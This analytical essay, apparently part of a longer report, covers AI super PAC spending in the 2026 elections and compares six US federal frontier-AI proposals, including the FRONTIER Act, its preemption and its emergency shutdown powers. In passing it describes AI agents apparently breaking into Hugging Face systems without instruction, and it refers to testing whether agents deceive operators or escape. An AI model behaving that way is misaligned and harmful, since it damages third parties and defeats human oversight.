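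A one-point effect from the ads could have decided the Montana or Arizona race only if the final margin was very small, and even then House Majority PAC and the candidates' own campaigns could claim credit for that point. Gomez's race resembled a primary, where ads work better, but overcoming his 18.4-point deficit would have required more than 9% of voters to switch to him. If the ads reached half of the voters, they would have had to persuade about 18% of those who saw them to switch. No experiment of this kind gives reason to expect a month of online video to do that.

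A better test would compare the three districts with others that had similar ratings, candidates and fundraising but no ads from Guardrails Alliance. With three districts, or four if North Carolina is included, such a comparison could detect only a very large effect.

### What the losses can show about the letter's threat

Guardrails Alliance opposed four candidates in the general election, and all four lost. Like Fairshake's 92% record, this doesn't show that the spending changed the results. Feely's district already leaned Democratic, Buckhout was challenging an incumbent whose party was having a strong year, and Gomez faced an ethics investigation. The super PAC may have chosen these races because the candidates were beatable, which would have been a sensible use of a small budget.

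The losses are even weaker evidence about Guardrails Action's letter. Testing its conditional threat would require comparing how candidates who agreed and candidates who refused fared, but the super PAC chose its targets because they had industry backing. At most, their defeats suggest that the industry's support was not enough to protect a candidate.

Politicians may still draw a stronger conclusion. White told National Public Radio in June that a major aim of the AI super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She expected whichever side won to make use of its victories. A legislator who hears that four industry-backed candidates faced Guardrails Alliance and lost may not consider the district ratings. Fairshake gained much of its reputation from Brown's defeat in 2024, though that race also had many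 other explanations.

Democrats in safe seats have the most reason to take notice, because a challenger from their own party can beat them whatever the national mood. Gomez's case suggests that industry money makes things worse for an incumbent who is already in trouble. A Republican in a swing district can more easily blame Trump for the November results and keep the same position on AI.

The industry's weak results may have helped the letter's cause more than the $1.2 million did. Candidates had kept quiet about AI because they feared millions of dollars in attack ads, but in the general election Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races. Pat Lowell, the invented House candidate, would have less reason to keep quiet in 2028 than in 2026. She would still have some reason, because Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left, more than twice what it had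 spent against Bores.

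## AI bills before Congress, October to December 2026

When the Guardrails Action letter became public on 7 October 2026, politicians who wanted to commit to AI safety regulation could choose from six federal proposals. Members of Congress had introduced only two, the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The other four were a draft bill, a list of principles, an idea that two House members had described at a conference, and a Senate negotiation known mainly from unnamed sources.

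### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, five weeks after Guardrails Action and more than 130 other groups had asked Congress to reject their June draft, the Great American AI Act. The new bill supplies the text for one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It has 74 pages and deals only with frontier models. The June draft had 269 pages and also covered workers, cybersecurity and research.

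The sponsors had released the June draft to collect comments. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor also objected, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.

The text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to the one before:

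- A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan and follow it. An outside auditor checks every year whether it did.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough.

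An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the safety plans, but the companies would write the plans and choose their own risk thresholds, so the verifiers would matter a lot. They would report at least every six months and examine models that a company uses only internally. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, although each company would choose its own verifier.

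A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. American regulators often weigh costs against benefits in this way, but many people would not accept a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, especially if others received most of the benefits.

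The bill fines a company up to $1 million a day for refusing the verifier's assessment, withholding information or misrepresenting its response, but failing the assessment doesn't by itself lead to a fine. The Commerce Department could write regulations that make corrective action compulsory, but a department that dislikes regulation could write weak ones.

The government's power to stop a model is much stronger. The secretary of commerce could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. A temporary order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. After that, the secretary could issue a 90-day order and renew it repeatedly. Courts could not review the temporary order until the secretary issued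 a final one, except on constitutional claims, so a company might have to keep a model switched off for a month before a judge looked at the case. A company that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

However, the bill would never require the secretary to issue an order. It would also make this procedure the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary thought the danger was exaggerated and didn't act, no one else in the federal government could restrict the model for that reason.

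If the bill had been law when the Hugging Face break-in happened, OpenAI would probably have had to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours as a loss of control. The public might still have learned little, because the reports would be confidential and the department's annual summary would leave out names. The secretary would have struggled to justify an emergency order by citing the break-in alone, since it apparently injured nobody, but could have argued that the same agents might do something worse.

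*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the legislation, describes the FRONTIER Act as "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong emergency power attached. That seems right. The bill would give the government far more information than it has now, but very little authority over a release that worries the verifier without threatening an imminent disaster.

The bill, H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, partly endorsed it in October and supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. Democratic leaders were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them in proposing it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass. In April, the Tech Oversight Project had asked him and four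 other members to disavow Leading the Future.

### Cantwell's principles and the Beyer-Jacobs proposal

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on the same day as the Guardrails Action letter. The letter is unlikely to have prompted the framework, since its file name includes "10.5", which suggests that her staff had a version ready on 5 October. No sponsor of any of the six proposals is known to have cited the letter, Guardrails Action or Guardrails Alliance.

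Cantwell wants NIST, the federal agency that develops technical standards, to write enforceable rules for frontier models. Developers could not release a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such check before release. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell had cosponsored a bill that relied on voluntary testing standards instead.

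The government and outside experts would share the testing. An aide told Roll Call that testing whether AI helps with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third parties might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This division is sensible because private auditors shouldn't need expertise in building nuclear weapons. The aide said later negotiations would set the penalties, which could be civil or criminal. The framework contains no bill text and does not mention preemption.

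House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs previewed a bill at The Curve, an AI conference, the week before the letter. According to Hashim and Irwin, the bill would create a federal agency to set standards and give the government an "emergency switch" to shut models down. Both members disliked the FRONTIER Act's preemption. They had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear who would test models or what would justify using the switch. Beyer had also led a bipartisan call for urgent AI regulation in September, which Common Dreams covered in *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026).

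### The Senate negotiation

Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would create a duty of care, a legal obligation for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some unsafe models, although a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would also override state AI laws.

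The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of a role for "independent judges". If Cruz meant private evaluators, a company might be able to choose its own evaluator, as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

*US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Klobuchar promised in July to advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce it the following week, and that Gold's sources saw it as the only bill with a chance before 2027. A month later, the negotiators still seemed far from a deal.

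### A liability bill and a ban

Besides the FRONTIER Act, Trahan published a draft liability bill on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Courts would decide each case after the harm happens. The threat of large payments can make companies careful in advance, but it works poorly for disasters too large for a company to pay for.

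Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar took the opposite approach in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover systems already in use. That depends on how the bill defines the precursor traits. A definition broad enough to catch every dangerous system could also ban products that millions of people rely on.

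| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who tests the models | What government could stop | Penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Commerce Department sets minimums; companies write their plans | Auditors and licensed verifiers hired by the companies | Development, release or internal use, if catastrophe is imminent | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
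| Cantwell (principles) | NIST | Government and independent experts | Release without a passed audit | Undecided | Not mentioned |
| Beyer-Jacobs (previewed) | New federal agency | Not announced | Models, through an emergency switch | Not announced | Sponsors dislike FRONTIER's preemption |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar (reported) | Duty of care in law; details unsettled | In dispute | Release of some unsafe models | Not reported | Overridden |
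| Trahan liability bill (draft) | Courts, through lawsuits | No testing reported | Nothing reported | Damages paid to victims | Not reported |
| Sanders-Casar (introduced) | Congress sets a ban; new AI department | Not reported | Superintelligent AI, its precursors and advanced development | Criminal, by Reason's account | Not reported |

### Which proposals meet the demands

Guardrails Action's known request, a commitment to "safety regulations", is too vague to rule out any of the six bills except perhaps the liability bill. The September letter to the Senate is a better test of the bills, although its signatories were not all progressives. They wanted binding government standards, independent evaluation that covers development, and freedom for states to go further.

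The FRONTIER Act does well on evaluation, since verifiers would see unreleased models and internal systems. It partly meets the demand for government standards, because companies would have to follow their plans but would keep a lot of control over what the plans contain. It does not meet the demand on state laws.

Cantwell's framework meets the demands on standards and evaluation, and its audit before release goes further than the September letter. Nobody can score it on state laws until she takes a position on them, and the lack of one also makes it the easiest proposal for a nervous candidate to support. Pat Lowell, the invented House candidate, could endorse it without voting for anything, naming a penalty or saying what should happen to her own state's law.

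The Beyer-Jacobs proposal would probably suit Guardrails Action best on the evidence so far, because its sponsors want a federal regulator and dislike preemption, as the coalition does. But they still have to write the sections on testing and penalties, where weak bills usually fall short.

The Senate bill would let the government block dangerous models, as Design It For Us wants, but it would also override state laws. The groups would have to decide whether they cared more about gaining that power or keeping the state laws. Trahan's liability bill meets none of the September requirements, though it could work alongside one that meets them. The Sanders-Casar ban goes much further than the September signatories' demands, and a politician could support their standards while thinking a ban is a mistake.

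### Is preemption worth the price?

The practical argument for preemption is that a federal AI standard may need it to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Before the election, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to pass a national standard, according to *Cantwell signals openness AI framework*, an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. After the election, Democrats needed Republican votes. Cruz said a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", so Democrats who refuse to discuss preemption may never get enough Republican support.

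A single federal rule can also be defended on its merits. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. If that state is California, voters in Texas have no say in the decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of state laws to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The federal government can also use classified information when it tests models, which no state can do.

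The patchwork was still small in 2026, though. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI itself referred to an "emerging consensus" in them in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), and asked for a national framework built on it. Complying with three similar laws can't be a very heavy burden for companies that spend billions of dollars on training.

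Opponents mainly fear that Congress would replace state laws that work with a federal law that might not. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the June draft could override all three state laws. The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects than that draft's three-year freeze but has no end date. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws such as those on fraud. Their attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law.

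The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects it covers, but its effect on existing laws is unclear because "new" could be read in two ways. If it means later than the federal act, California could keep its current law but not strengthen it. If it means anything beyond what federal law requires, California would also lose parts of its current law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' statement from Obernolte's office, promises a "uniform national standard", which suggests the second meaning, but a court might have to decide.

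The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin as soon as the president signed the bill. Companies would have a year to publish their federal safety plans, and the verifiers would take longer to start work. Under the broad reading of "new", California could lose its power to enforce rules on safety plans a year before the federal rules applied.

California's current law is not obviously better than the federal bill. It gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours, and California's law lacks the Act's licensed verifiers and emergency orders. California's law protects whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act has no section on them. The June draft would have protected them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

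The greater loss would be the states' ability to respond to new developments. Suppose developers learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so these models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. States might not be able to fill the gap with their own audit or disclosure rules. This is a real weakness in the bill, because developers have repeatedly found ways to get more out of less computing.

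ARI argued in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that states should keep full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. Waiting for implementation would close the timing gap. A compromise could go further by delaying preemption until federal audits had begun and ending it after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Republicans might accept this because companies would still get one national rule for a while. The September signatories might not, because they wanted states to always have the right to add rules.

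### Could existing law do the job?

Wimbish and Dayen asked why Democrats did not "just use existing laws". They thought Jacob Coxon's warning had set off a "mass panic" that made good policy less likely. They also distrusted the solutions AI companies proposed. Dario Amodei had suggested letting the largest companies coordinate on slowing down, which Wimbish and Dayen saw as a step toward a cartel. A frightened Congress could easily give these companies an antitrust exemption they would never otherwise receive.

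A lot of existing law applies to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker, and breaking into someone else's computer is a federal crime. An administration that wanted to restrain AI companies could start using these laws immediately, whereas the FRONTIER Act would take a year or more to have much effect.

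But these laws apply poorly to the Hugging Face break-in. Federal computer crime law generally requires intent to gain access without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not tell the agents to attack anyone. A victim can sue for negligence instead, but needs internal evidence that the company holds. None of these laws gives an outsider a general right to inspect an unreleased model.

The argument from existing law is strongest against a hurried bill that protects companies. It also weighs against preemption, because California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws. A federal act that replaced those laws with weak rules could leave the public worse off than no act.

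The White House preferred voluntary measures to binding rules. In June Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The administration and several leading companies later published a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left some questions unanswered. Companies can agree on such a commitment much faster than Congress can pass a law, but they can also abandon it much faster, so it meets none of the three September requirements.

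### After the election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers, but Republicans still controlled the lame-duck session. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would use the session to force through a bill of their choice. Cantwell was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, which gave Republicans a reason to hurry and Democrats an equally good reason to wait. Republicans could not pass an ordinary bill through the Senate without some Democratic votes.

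Neither chamber appears to have passed any of the six proposals by early December. Supporters of preemption could still try to attach it to the annual defense bill. Otherwise the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar ban would lapse with the old Congress.

Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, also called on the next Congress to set AI safety standards and hoped for more attention to consumer protection, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that OpenAI had been lobbying Congress to act on AI since at least September.

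In November, Casar moved to a narrower target. He called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Such a ban might attract members who would never vote to ban superintelligence, and it would directly address the danger Coxon had described. But it would be hard to write, because developers already use AI to write code for its successors, and the ban would have to distinguish a useful tool from a system that improves itself. Cantwell's framework offers one possible distinction. It would require companies to report unsafe cases in which a model develops itself or other models "without human instruction", according to Roll Call. If a ban used that wording, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each step without really checking it.

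In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

President Trump can still veto bills after the Democrats' victory. His term lasts until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. His administration opposed a pause and favored voluntary commitments, so a ban has almost no chance of becoming law before his term ends. He might sign a bill with binding audits if it also preempted state laws, so Democrats who won without promising preemption may still have to offer it to him.
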